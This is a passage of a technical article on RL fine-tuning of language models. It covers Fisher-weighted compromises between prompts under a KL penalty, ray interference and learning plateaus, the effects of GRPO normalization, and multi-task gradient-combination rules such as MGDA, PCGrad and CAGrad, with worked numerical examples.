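If the policy stays close to the reference model, the compromise has an approximate formula for any number of weights. Gopalan and colleagues expand the objective around the reference weights θ_0, keeping the first-order change in reward and the second-order KL penalty. With δ = θ − θ_0, the result is

J(θ) ≈ constant + bᵀδ − (β/2) δᵀFδ

Here b is the gradient of the expected reward at θ_0 and F is the Fisher matrix. The maximum is at δ = F⁻¹b/β.

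Both b and F are averages over prompts, b = Σ w_x b_x and F = Σ w_x F_x. Let θ_x be the best weights for prompt x trained alone. The same calculation for that prompt gives b_x = βF_x(θ_x − θ_0). Substituting this into the joint solution yields

θ* ≈ (Σ_x w_x F_x)⁻¹ Σ_x w_x F_x θ_x

The compromise is the Fisher-weighted mean of the per-prompt optima. Each prompt has the most influence in directions that strongly affect its responses, and none in directions that don't affect them.

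Suppose two prompts have equal shares and differ along one direction in weight space. The first has its optimum at 1 and Fisher information 4, and the second has its optimum at −1 and Fisher information 1. The compromise is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. Each prompt's gap is about half its Fisher information times the squared distance between its optimum and the compromise, so the gap is 0.32 nats for the first prompt and 1.28 nats for the second. The less sensitive prompt ends up four times as far from its target in nats.

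When one logit controls whether an answer is right, the Fisher information is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the probability of a right answer. If the logits for two prompts are equally sensitive to the weights, a prompt that the model solves half the time has about 25 times the influence of one that it solves 1% of the time. This difference alone can leave the compromise policy further from the targets of difficult prompts, even when they make up as much of the training data as the others.

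The formula requires the expansion to be accurate at both the joint optimum and the per-prompt optima, which Gopalan and colleagues ensure by taking β large. It also assumes that training reaches the optimum and that F is invertible. If F is not invertible, the pseudo-inverse they use selects the smallest displacement among equally good ones. When β is as small as the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, the formula indicates which prompts are likely to have more influence, but not how large their gaps are.

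*Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging* (2021) uses a similar average to combine separately trained models, with a diagonal approximation to each Fisher matrix. According to the paper, the method may perform worse when the models' parameters are far apart, a limitation that also applies here.

### Estimating a prompt's gap

Rearranging the objective for one prompt expresses the gap in terms of three quantities:

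gap(x) = log Z(x) − E[r]/β + KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

The expected reward and the KL divergence are estimated from the trained model's own responses. Averaging r/β − log(π_θ/π_ref) over these responses gives an unbiased estimate of log Z(x) minus the gap. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) uses this approach for target distributions in general. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) looks for a better estimator of the KL term than the simple average.

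Log Z(x) is usually the hardest term to estimate, because responses that the reference model rarely generates can dominate it. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) gives upper and lower bounds that approach the true value with more computation.

A right-or-wrong reward makes the problem much simpler. If the reference model succeeds with probability p_0, Dymetman's formulas give

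Z = 1 − p_0 + p_0 e^(1/β), target success rate = p_0 e^(1/β) / Z

With p_0 = 0.10 and β = 1/3, Z is 0.90 + 0.10 × 20.09 = 2.91 and the target success rate is 0.69. Suppose the trained model succeeds only 5% of the time. Then log Z is 1.0677 and E[r]/β is 0.15. The KL divergence from the reference model is at least the divergence between success rates of 0.05 and 0.10, which is

0.05 log(0.05/0.10) + 0.95 log(0.95/0.90) = 0.0167

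The gap is therefore at least 1.0677 − 0.15 + 0.0167, or about 0.93 nats. Before training it was 0.77.

This is only a lower bound because it ignores differences among the correct responses and among the wrong ones. Suppose a model reaches the target rate of 0.69, but its correct responses are all the same solution, one that made up a twentieth of the reference model's correct responses. Even if its wrong responses keep their original proportions, its gap is 0.69 × log 20, or about 2.07 nats, because it has lost the variety that the penalty was meant to preserve.

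The reference success rate also needs to be estimated carefully when it is small. At β = 0.1, a prompt that the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts has log Z = 3.14. Sixty-four attempts would most likely all fail, which would give an estimate of zero and understate the gap by more than 3 nats.

Since e^(1/β) is greater than 1, the target success rate is never below the reference rate. If the true success rate on a training prompt falls below the reference rate, the policy has therefore departed from its target. A measured fall must be larger than the sampling error to show this, and distinguishing 5% from 10% by two standard errors takes about 220 attempts from each model. A low success rate that has not fallen is weaker evidence of a departure, because the target itself may be low. With β = 1/3, a prompt that the reference model solves 1% of the time has a target rate of only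 17%.

A clear fall can have several causes. Other prompts may have pulled on the shared weights, but the run may also have stopped too early, followed noisy gradients or used an algorithm with a different target. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of harm that does not come from shared weights. It proves that DPO and a broad family of related losses cannot improve prompts where the reference model is poor without moving away from the optimum on prompts where the reference model is already optimal, because these losses apply the same regularization to every prompt. The optimum in this result can be any standard of good behaviour, not just the tilted target. The most direct check for interference is to train on the affected prompt alone, with the same algorithm and enough steps, and see whether the gap closes.

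### Without a penalty or with normalized advantages

Many recent large-scale runs have no explicit KL penalty, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. At β = 0, the tilted target no longer exists, and the objective for right-or-wrong rewards is the average success rate. As β approaches 0, the target approaches the reference model restricted to correct responses. This limit cannot replace the target in the gap formula, because the divergence is infinite for any policy that ever gives a wrong response. The natural substitute is the failure rate, 1 − p.

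Removing the penalty can replace a compromise with a policy that always fails on one prompt. With a single shared logit and equal shares, the average success rate is 0.5 for every value of p, so every p is optimal. With shares of 3:1, the average is 0.25 + 0.5p, which is highest at p = 1, where the model always answers correctly for 97 and incorrectly for 91.

A theorem by Shenfeld and colleagues, restated in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that on-policy training stays near its starting point even without a penalty. For right-or-wrong rewards and under suitable conditions, policy gradient converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the initial one. The theorem requires the set of reachable policies to be convex, so that any mixture of two reachable distributions is also reachable, but neural networks don't generally meet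 this condition. It also assumes that a fully correct policy is reachable, so it doesn't apply when the policy has to compromise between prompts.

Normalizing advantages changes the objective again. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that for right-or-wrong rewards and no penalty, several algorithms each maximize the average of an increasing function of p(x). The function is close to arcsin √p for GRPO with large groups, and close to log p for rejection sampling, which trains only on correct responses. Davis and Recht note that the choice of function makes no difference at the global optimum if the policy can answer every question correctly, but that its effect across many questions is otherwise hard to predict.

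The choice of function matters when the prompts share a single logit. With shares of 3:1 and no penalty, both the plain success rate and GRPO's function lead to p = 1, where the prompt with the smaller share has a success rate of zero. The logarithm leads to p = 0.75 because it falls steeply as a success rate approaches zero, so that prompt keeps a success rate of 25%.

Vojnovic and Yun's analysis gives the corresponding result for GRPO as published, with the penalty restored at β = 0.5. In the limit of large groups, and ignoring clipping, the two prompts' normalized reward gradients on the shared logit are +√(p(1−p)) and −√(p(1−p)). The gradient of the penalty is β(p − 0.5). With shares of 3 : 1, the weighted reward gradients balance the penalty gradient when 0.5√(p(1−p)) = 0.5(p − 0.5), which gives p = 0.854. Success on 91 is then 0.146, compared with 0.269 under the original objective.

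With the same settings, GRPO on the 97 prompt alone would settle at 0.947 instead of the tilted target's 0.881, a gap of about 0.03 nats without any interference. Any estimate of interference in a GRPO run should therefore compare joint training with GRPO on the single prompt, and not only with the tilted target.

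## How early success on some prompts can hold back others

A model with one private weight per prompt and one shared weight can reach both prompts' targets, but it may take a long time. Schaul and colleagues use such a model to show how a prompt on which the model often succeeds can hold back one on which it rarely does. They call the effect ray interference because their plot of training paths looks a little like a ray fish. It requires negative interference between the prompts and slow learning wherever success is rare. On-policy training meets the second condition because the model learns from its own responses, so when it rarely succeeds, it has few successes to learn from.

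### The equations of motion

The setting is a contextual bandit, a task in which a learner sees a context, takes one action and immediately receives a reward. The contexts are the questions about 97 and 91, the actions are "yes" and "no", and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. There is no KL penalty for now. As before, the logit of the correct answer is a + c for 97 and b − c for 91, where the shared weight c is a bias towards "yes".

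Let p_1 and p_2 be the success probabilities on 97 and 91, and let s_i = p_i(1−p_i). In the order (a, b, c), the gradients are

∇p_1 = s_1 (1, 0, 1) and ∇p_2 = s_2 (0, 1, −1)

Their inner product is −s_1s_2, and the cosine is still −1/2 at every setting of the weights. Training follows the sum of the two gradients. In the limit of small steps, each success probability changes at a rate equal to the inner product of its own gradient with that sum:

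dp_1/dt = s_1(2s_1 − s_2)

dp_2/dt = s_2(2s_2 − s_1)

Time t is the step size multiplied by the number of updates. Both rates are zero at the four corners, where each success probability is 0 or 1. Training moves away from the corner where both probabilities are 0 and toward the one where both are 1. The other two corners are saddle points, which the weights approach from some directions and move away from in others. Near a saddle point, the model almost always answers one question correctly and almost never the other.

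Success on 97 falls whenever s_1 is less than half of s_2. Schaul and colleagues use the term "winner-take-all region" for a region where one success probability rises while the others fall or stall. When both probabilities are small, s_i is close to p_i, so a starting point lies in such a region if one probability is less than half the other. If starting points cover all ratios of p_1 to p_2 and are spread evenly by angle around the origin, about 59% of them lie in such a region.

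Suppose the model starts with a success rate of 5% on 97 and 30% on 91. Then s_1 is 0.0475 and s_2 is 0.21, which puts the start well inside the region where 97 loses. Integrating the equations numerically gives this path:

| Time | Success on 97 | Success on 91 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 30% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 50% |
| 8 | 1.8% | 88% |
| 31 | 1.1% | 98% |
| 96 | 5.0% | 99% |
| 110 | 50% | 96% |

Success on 97 falls until the model has nearly mastered 91 and the gradient on 91 fades. By then s_1 is only about 0.011, so success on 97 recovers slowly. Around time 56, total success is rising at about one two-hundredth of its initial speed, which creates a plateau in the learning curve before it steepens again. Training on 97 alone from the same weights would reach 50% at about time 12. With a step size of 0.1, this takes about 120 updates, compared with 1,100 with joint training. Success on 91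 falls slightly at the end because of the same conflict, but now the gradient on 97 is larger.

### Removing either condition

Without the shared weight c, each question has its own table entry and the gradients are at right angles. Each success probability rises at a rate of s_i², regardless of the other. Success on 97 rises from 5% to 50% by about time 25 without ever falling. The saddle points still exist, but far fewer paths pass near them.

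Supervised learning removes the plateaus even though the gradients still conflict, with a cosine of −1/2. If a teacher supplies the correct answers and the model raises their log-probability, each direction vector is multiplied by 1 − p instead of p(1 − p). The question with the lower success rate then has the larger gradient, so success on 97 rises from the start. Schaul and colleagues prove that in this case the only stationary point is the corner where both questions are mastered, and that the learning curve has no plateaus.

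They also give a more general condition. Suppose each prompt's gradient is a direction vector multiplied by a learning factor f(p) that depends only on the prompt's success probability p. If f(0) = 0 for some prompt, there is a saddle point where the model has mastered every other prompt and always fails that one. In the bandit, drawing 10% of the actions at random makes f(0) positive, because the learner then sometimes tries the right action, no matter how unlikely that action is under its own policy.

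In simulations where each update used one sampled action per context and total success across the two contexts started at 0.2, 20% of on-policy runs crossed a plateau where total success rose at a rate of 10⁻⁵ or less. On the exact path, a rate of 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a success rate of roughly 0.2% on the weaker context. Even a plateau where total success rose ten times faster made training take about ten times as long as on a balanced path. Separate networks, uniformly random actions and supervised learning each eliminated the problem, while deeper or wider networks did not change the basic pattern.

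With eight contexts and eight actions, training typically mastered about three contexts before its first plateau. It then learned the rest roughly one at a time, with plateaus that grew exponentially longer. Schaul and colleagues suggest two reasons. Interference from other contexts reduces success on the last contexts for the longest time, so their success rate is very low when training begins to improve them. Progress on them also disturbs the contexts already learned, whose gradients then undo part of the change.

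### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

The bandit uses the plain policy gradient. With large groups, GRPO's normalization divides that gradient by √(p(1−p)), which gives a learning factor of

p(1−p) / √(p(1−p)) = √(p(1−p))

and the first equation of motion becomes

dp_1/dt = s_1(2√s_1 − √s_2)

With the division, success on 97 falls when √s_1 < ½√s_2, or s_1 < ¼s_2. With the plain gradient, it falls when s_1 < ½s_2. Near the origin, the share of starting directions in a winner-take-all region drops from 59% to 31%. The region and the saddle points remain because the learning factor is still zero at p = 0. The division matters more when the conflict is weaker. For two gradients with a cosine of −0.1 and direction vectors of equal length, the condition changes from s_1 < 0.1s_2 to s_1 < 0.01s_2.

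The start at 5% and 30% is still just inside the smaller region, since 0.0475 is below 0.0525, but success on 97 now falls only to about 4.3% before recovering. Reaching 50% takes 2.8 times as long as it would when training on 97 alone with the same normalization, compared with almost nine times as long under the plain gradient.

Ge, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without the division on easy and hard sets of grade-school mathematics problems. At iteration 300, training accuracy on the easy set was about 95% with the division and 92% without it, compared with about 85% and 78% on the hard set. The larger gain on hard problems is consistent with the bandit example, but it doesn't establish interference, because the division strengthens updates on rarely solved prompts whether or not other prompts interfere. Bay and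 Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, found a similar pattern when they simulated 6,000 prompts, each modelled as a single logit. GRPO raised success on the hardest prompts, while the version without the division stalled on them.

### Groups with no successes

The square root assumes very large groups. At a success rate of 1%, only about 15% of 16-response groups contain at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁶). The other 85% contribute no reward gradient, while updates for other prompts keep changing the shared weights.

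Bay and Yearick derive the exact update for a group of G responses of which k are correct. It is √(k(G−k))/G times the difference between the average log-probability gradients of the correct and the incorrect responses. In the bandit this difference is just the direction vector, so the average of √(k(G−k))/G over random groups is the learning factor. For a success rate of 1% and G = 16, it is about 0.037, compared with 0.0995 in the large-group limit. When successes are very rare, nearly every informative group has exactly one, and the factor is approximately

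p√(G−1)

Davis and Recht's finite-group formula has the same limit. When successes are rare, then, the learning factor is proportional to p, as it was without normalization, but is almost four times as large when G is 16. Suppose the model answers correctly for 91 half the time. Success on 97 then falls on average if it starts below about 15% with the plain gradient, 6.7% with normalization and very large groups, or 9% with normalization and groups of 16.

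Groups without a reward signal are common. Bay and Yearick calculate from recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong. In a GRPO run reported in *EP-GRPO* (2026), also with groups of eight, the proportion rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training. These figures include prompts the model always solves, so the rise may be partly due to the model learning to solve more prompts every time.

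Sometimes almost all uninformative groups are ones in which every answer is wrong. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a small model that, under one prompt format, answered only 0.08% of questions correctly. All eight answers in a group would be wrong 99.4% of the time, so a planned run of 6,400 groups would have yielded about 40 informative ones. Adding three worked examples to the prompt, without any training, raised the success rate to 18.3% and the share of informative groups to 80%.

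A prompt with no successes can therefore stall for lack of a learning signal, even without interference from other prompts. According to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), models showed little or no improvement in reward on hard problem sets even when they trained only on those sets. With ray interference, updates for other prompts can also make rare successes even less likely.

### How far a KL penalty helps

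A KL penalty tends to pull a falling prompt back. Let u_i be the logit of the correct answer and let u_i,ref be its value in the reference model. With the exact penalty and no normalization, the learning factor in the bandit becomes

s_i [1 − β(u_i − u_i,ref)]

The bracketed term rises above 1 when success falls below the reference rate, and shrinks to zero as a prompt approaches its target. Both changes favour the weaker prompt. If the starting model, with success rates of 5% and 30%, is also the reference model, success on 97 falls to about 3.7% with β at 0.5 and to 1.1% with no penalty. With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, it still falls to about 1.3%.

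The KL penalty has little effect when β is small because s_i multiplies both the penalty and reward terms. As success becomes rare, s_i shrinks faster than the bracketed expression grows. Nguyen and colleagues make a related argument about language models, based on how little this form of KL divergence penalizes omitted responses. They also argue that clipping has little influence on prompts outside the current batch, where much of the interference occurs.

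By contrast, GRPO's published penalty exerts an average pull of β(p_ref − p) on the logit, which does not vanish as p approaches zero. But if success has fallen from 5% to 1% and β is 0.04, the pull is only 0.0016, about 4% of the average reward factor of 0.037 for groups of 16. In the bandit, 99% of that pull comes from sampled correct responses, so a group with no correct responses supplies almost none of it.

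*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO's success probability on a prompt eventually converges to a value above the reference model's. The proof assumes that the policy reaches its optimum in each round of training, and it extends to approximate policies only if their errors stay small. On a prompt in a winner-take-all region, the policy may be far from that optimum for much of a run, even when the weights can reach every target, as they can in this bandit.

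### From the bandit to a language model

The factor p(1−p) is not peculiar to the bandit. For any policy with right-or-wrong rewards,

∇p = p(1−p) (ḡ_correct − ḡ_wrong)

where the two terms in brackets are the average log-probability gradients of correct and of wrong responses. In the bandit, this difference is a fixed vector. In a language model, its length and direction change during training. Two prompts may therefore conflict at one stage and help each other at another, and a low success rate does not by itself guarantee a small gradient.

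When a model chooses between only two answers, it also has little to learn that helps on every prompt. Schaul and colleagues added actions that were wrong in every context, while holding initial success fixed. Plateaus became less likely, because learning to avoid those actions helped in all contexts. Language models have many mistakes like these to unlearn, such as stopping before giving an answer.

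Easy prompts may even make hard ones learnable. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer that must carry out a chain of operations in the right order and is rewarded only for the final result. On long chains, the untrained model does no better than guessing, and its gradient is exponentially small. When chain lengths are mixed, training on short chains improves the attention pattern that longer ones also need. If each length is only a moderate multiple of the one before, the model steadily learns one length after another. If the gaps are large, success on the longer chains stays near zero for a long time and then rises abruptly. The model starts with the individual operations built in and fixed, which favours transfer, but the result shows that a long plateau can occur without negative interference.

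A plateau in a language model's learning curve is weak evidence of ray interference. Schaul and colleagues note that plateaus are far from universal in deep reinforcement learning, and propose checking the two conditions separately. Training a separate network on each component with the same fixed data removes the interference. Fixing the data distribution or training less on-policy weakens the link between success and learning speed. If the plateau disappears, ray interference was the likely cause. Qu and colleagues use the theory to explain why adding easy problems slowed progress on hard ones, based on comparisons with training on the hard problems alone.

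## Rules for combining conflicting gradients

Ordinary training averages the gradients in a batch even when they conflict. Researchers in multi-task learning have proposed other rules for combining them, each with a different compromise among the tasks. Two tasks with gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1) are enough to compare the rules. Their cosine is −0.89. A small step along an update d improves task i at a rate of g_i · d per unit of step size, so the average, (−0.5, 0.5), improves task 2 at a rate of 1.5 but worsens task 1 at a rate of 0.5.

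### Weights and gradient lengths

In weighted averaging, or linear scalarization, the developer chooses weights w_i that sum to one, and the algorithm follows Σ w_i g_i to maximize weighted average performance. For prompts, the weights are their shares of training. In the example, a weight of w on task 1 gives the update (3w − 2, 1 − w), which improves task 1 if w is above 2/3 and task 2 if w is below 5/7. Both improve only if w is between about 0.67 and 0.71. This range moves as the gradients change, so weights that help both tasks at one step may harm one of them later.

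*GradNorm* (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2017) measures the length of each task's weighted gradient during training and adjusts the task weights to bring these lengths closer to their mean. The method also aims to make all tasks learn at the same pace (*Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks*, a 2020 survey), so a task that has made less progress since the start gets a higher target length. A single setting, α, controls how much higher.

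With α = 0, only the lengths matter. In the example they are 1 and 2.24, with a mean of 1.62. Scaling both gradients to the mean length and averaging them gives (0.085, 0.362), which improves both tasks. The average of two equally long gradients bisects the angle between them, so it never harms either task to first order. With three or more tasks, two similar gradients can still outweigh a third that opposes them. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a related adjustment, but it depends on a prompt's success rate, not directly on its gradient's length.

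### Rules that use the angle

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds the weights that make the weighted average as short as possible:

minimize ‖Σ w_i g_i‖² subject to w_i ≥ 0 and Σ w_i = 1

Sener and Koltun's *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) adapted MGDA, an older algorithm, to deep networks. Among updates of a given length, MGDA's gives the greatest improvement on whichever task improves least. In the example, the squared length is (3w − 2)² + (1 − w)², which is smallest at w = 0.7. The update is (0.1, 0.3), and both tasks improve at a rate of 0.1. The rates are equal because the shortest vector is perpendicular to the line joining the two gradients. For task 2, this rate is only a fifteenth of its rate under plain averaging.

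Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed projecting conflicting gradients, or PCGrad:

1. Take one task's gradient and compare it with each other task's original gradient, in random order.
2. Whenever the inner product is negative, subtract the component that lies along the other gradient.
3. Do the same for every task, then average the results.

In the example, g₁ becomes (0.2, 0.4) and g₂ becomes (0, 1). Their average is (0.1, 0.7), which improves the first task at a rate of 0.1 and the second at 0.5. With two conflicting tasks, each improves at half its squared gradient length times (1 − cos²), which is never negative. This does not hold with more tasks, because removing a conflict with a third gradient can bring back a conflict with the second.

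Yu and colleagues argue that conflict between gradients does damage only when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the curvature is high. A step then improves the dominant task less than its gradient predicts and harms the other task more. They prove that, under similar conditions, one PCGrad step on two tasks leaves the total loss no higher than an ordinary gradient step would. But the proof requires a step size of at least 2/L, where L bounds the curvature of the total loss, while their convergence theorem allows at most 1/L. The guarantee therefore applies only to steps large enough that ordinary gradient descent may overshoot.

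Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, proposed CAGrad, which keeps the update close to the average gradient g₀. Within a set distance of g₀, it maximizes the smallest improvement rate:

maximize min_i g_i · d subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖

Setting c to 0 gives plain averaging, and very large values give MGDA's direction. At c = 0.5, the update in the example is about (−0.146, 0.5), which still harms task 1. Both tasks improve only when c exceeds about 0.71. As c approaches 1, the update approaches (0.2, 0.6), and the rate of improvement on each task approaches 0.2.

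| Rule | Update | Rate on task 1 | Rate on task 2 | Share of weight on g₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (−0.146, 0.5) | −0.146 | 0.793 | 63% |
| PCGrad | (0.1, 0.7) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 68% |
| Equal lengths | (0.085, 0.362) | 0.085 | 0.191 | 69% |
| CAGrad, c near 1 | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 70% |
| MGDA | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 70% |

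The last column is possible because every update in the table is a weighted sum of the two original gradients. For example, PCGrad's update is 1.5g₁ + 0.7g₂. Liu, Saluja and colleagues write PCGrad, CAGrad and several newer rules in this form, with weights recomputed at every step.

### Where each rule stops

A set of weights is Pareto-optimal if no other set improves one task without harming another. It is Pareto-stationary, a weaker condition, if no small step improves every task at once, or equivalently, if some weighted average of the task gradients is zero. The survey *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024) notes that for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, a Pareto-stationary point need not be Pareto-optimal.

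Averaging with fixed weights stops only where that average is zero, while MGDA can stop at any Pareto-stationary point. For example, if the gradients are (1, 0) and (−2, 0), the plain average is (−0.5, 0) and training continues. MGDA stops because its weights of 2/3 and 1/3 cancel the gradients. PCGrad also stops, since each projection removes the whole gradient. For two convex losses, Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad ends either at the optimum of the total loss or at a point where the cosine between the two gradients is −1. They consider the second outcome unlikely in practice because gradients from small batches are noisy.

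Liu, Liu and colleagues describe CAGrad as converging to a minimum of the average loss L₀, but their theorem establishes only convergence to a stationary point. For c below 1, it states

Σ_{t=0}^{T} ‖∇L₀(θ_t)‖² ≤ 2(L₀(θ₀) − L₀*) / (α(1 − c²))

where α is the step size and L₀* is the lowest value that the average loss can approach. The right-hand side does not grow with the number of steps, so the average gradient must shrink towards zero. The theorem assumes smooth losses, exact gradients and plain steps that are small enough. CAGrad cannot stop early because its update lies within c‖g₀‖ of g₀, so its length is at least (1 − c)‖g₀‖. At c = 0.9, the bound is about five times as loose as for plain averaging.

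For prompts, the choice of rule can therefore change the final policy as well as the speed of training. Suppose again that a single logit controls the answers about 97 and 91, with β = 0.5 and target logits of 2 and −2. The two gradients point in opposite directions everywhere between the targets, so every logit there is Pareto-stationary. With shares of 3:1, averaging moves the logit from 0 to 1. MGDA and PCGrad leave it at 0, with even odds on both questions. Unlike averaging, they don't lower success on 91, but their average gap is 0.434 nats, compared with 0.314 nats for averaging. If CAGrad starts from the 3:1 average gradient, it reaches the same logit as averaging, but its updates are 1 − c times as large.

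MGDA can also stop early when the weights can reach every target. In the model with one private weight per question and one shared weight, suppose the reference model succeeds 5% of the time on 97 and 30% on 91. At β = 0.5, the initial gaps are 0.18 nats for 97 and 0.47 nats for 91. The gradients conflict throughout, so in the limit of small steps MGDA closes both gaps at the same rate. It stops when 97 reaches its target, because the gradient for 97 is then zero, and so is the shortest weighted average of the two gradients. This leaves a gap of about 0.29 nats on 91, which averaging or PCGrad would have closed.

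### The case for fixed weights

The first papers on these methods reported large gains. Yu and colleagues reported an absolute improvement of more than 30% in multi-task reinforcement learning. On ten robot manipulation tasks, Liu, Liu and colleagues reported success rates of 83% for CAGrad, 72% for PCGrad and 49% for ordinary joint training.

Later comparisons attributed much of these rules' advantage to weak baselines. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, stabilized ordinary training on the same robot benchmark by storing more past experience, penalizing large network weights and changing how they normalized rewards. None of the special rules then performed significantly better than weighting tasks equally, on either 10 or 50 tasks. Equal weighting also performed about as well as the special rules on three image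 benchmarks when the researchers added standard measures against overfitting.

One explanation for the benefit of these special rules is that they work partly by reducing overfitting. MGDA can stop at every point where plain averaging can, and at others too, so it may stop before it has fully fitted the training data. On a benchmark of 40 facial attributes, the summed gradient late in training was indeed larger under MGDA than under equal weights. If this explanation is right, better scores do not show that the rules resolved harmful conflicts.

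Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, compared MGDA, PCGrad and GradNorm with a range of fixed weights. They trained a small translation model from English into French and Chinese, varied French's share from 10% to 90%, and tuned the learning rate for each share. All three rules gave results on the same trade-off curve as the fixed weights, and in most runs their weights hardly changed during training. Computing separate gradients cut the speed from about 12 steps a second to 5. A deeper model with fixed weights ran at a similar speed and improved the entire curve.

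Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights were sufficient, whereas Xin and colleagues found that good results often needed unequal ones. On a street-scene benchmark, most of the best trade-offs came from giving image segmentation a weight below 0.2.

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) replied in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* by showing theoretically that fixed weights generally cannot reach every Pareto-optimal solution in two-layer linear networks with fewer hidden units than tasks. The unreachable solutions tend to balance the tasks. They also tried 100,000 sets of weights on three robot-arm prediction tasks, using a network with a single hidden unit. The resulting solutions clustered around good performance on one or two tasks, while MGDA found a more balanced one. With at least as many hidden units as tasks, however, the network could fit each task as well as a separate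 model could, and the choice of positive weights made no difference.

This limit is consistent with MGDA stopping where some weighted average of the gradients is zero. Fixing the weights at those values would make that point stationary too, but it need not be a maximum, so ordinary training might move away from it. A related difficulty arises in the questions about primes. With one shared logit and no KL penalty, no fixed weights single out an even split, because the weighted success rate is linear in the probability of "yes". With the penalty, fixed weights can reach every compromise between the two targets.

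Gama and Grassi (2025) found in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* that equal weights matched the special rules on easier problems but fell behind on harder ones. In predicting 11 properties of molecules, equal weights performed 136% worse than separate models on average, compared with 54% worse for the best special rule. Fixed weights copied from the end of that rule's training did as well as the rule itself. The rule therefore helped mainly by finding good weights, and changing them at every step added little. But copied weights were less reliable. Across runs, one set gave results from about 50% to 95% worse than separate models.

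In the same study, the mean cosine between each task's gradient and the average gradient predicted where equal weights would fall behind. It was about 0.7 on the problems where equal weights kept up and 0.3 on the molecules. All of these tests used supervised learning, and none included language tasks. The comparison by Kurin and colleagues is more relevant because it covers reinforcement learning, although it concerns robots. *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025) presents a newer rule, but on the ten robot tasks it lists the same success rates for PCGrad and CAGrad as Liu, Liu and colleagues did in 2021. Those figures don't settle whether the rules beat a well-tuned baseline.

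### From a few tasks to thousands of prompts

Most of these comparisons involved 2 to 50 tasks. The case for tuned fixed weights is harder to apply to individual prompts, because nobody could tune a separate weight by trial and error for each of the 144,000 questions in *DeepSeekMath*. Developers can still tune weights for a few groups of prompts, or use equal weights with no extra computation.

According to *Feed m Birds with One Scone* (2026), several of the special rules also need resources per step that grow with the number of tasks multiplied by the number of parameters. For a model with 7 billion weights, storing one gradient at two bytes per weight takes 14 gigabytes, so storing one for each of 512 prompts would take about 7 terabytes. Sener and Koltun avoid most of the extra computation by using gradients at a shared internal layer, but their method relies on each task having its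 own output layers, and a language model uses the same output layers for every prompt. Liu, Liu and colleagues instead compute separate gradients for a random sample of tasks and treat the rest as one task. On 50 robot tasks, this cut the time per update from 27.8 to 11.4 seconds, with a success rate of 50% instead of 52%.

A rule can only respond to conflicts within the current batch. If each random batch contains 512 of 144,000 prompts, two given prompts appear in the same batch about once in 280 passes through the data. When they are in different batches, the rule does not protect one prompt from an update for the other. Kurin and colleagues note that training on only some of the tasks at each update resembles continual learning, where a model learns tasks in sequence.

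Without a KL penalty, a prompt whose responses all receive the same reward has zero gradient. MGDA can put all its weight on such a prompt, which makes the update for the whole batch zero. Large batches almost certainly contain at least one of these prompts, so a developer would have to remove them before applying MGDA.

Sampling noise can also make gradients appear to conflict when they do not. *PiKE* (2025) reports that conflicts are rare in large-scale language-model training, where the gradients of different tasks are usually aligned or nearly at right angles. When two gradients are nearly at right angles, a little noise can change the sign of their measured inner product.

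Suppose two prompts both have a true gradient of 1 along a single weight. Training measures the first exactly, but measures the second as −0.5 half the time and 2.5 the other half. The plain average is then 0.25 or 1.75, which gives the correct mean of 1 over many batches. PCGrad treats the −0.5 as a conflict and makes no update in those batches, so its mean update is 0.875, an eighth too small. Larger errors can bias PCGrad upward instead, as when the second prompt's measurements are −2 and 4 and the mean update is 1.25. Noise can also shift the compromise that MGDA or CAGrad computes.

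Even tiny accidental conflicts add up in a large batch. Kurin and colleagues show that PCGrad adds weight to one of the original gradients each time it removes a conflict. Suppose a batch has 512 equally long gradients, and each conflicts with half of the others at a cosine of −0.01. PCGrad then gives every prompt about 3.6 times its original weight. Adam largely cancels an increase that all prompts share, but the conflicts vary by chance, so some prompts gain more weight than others.

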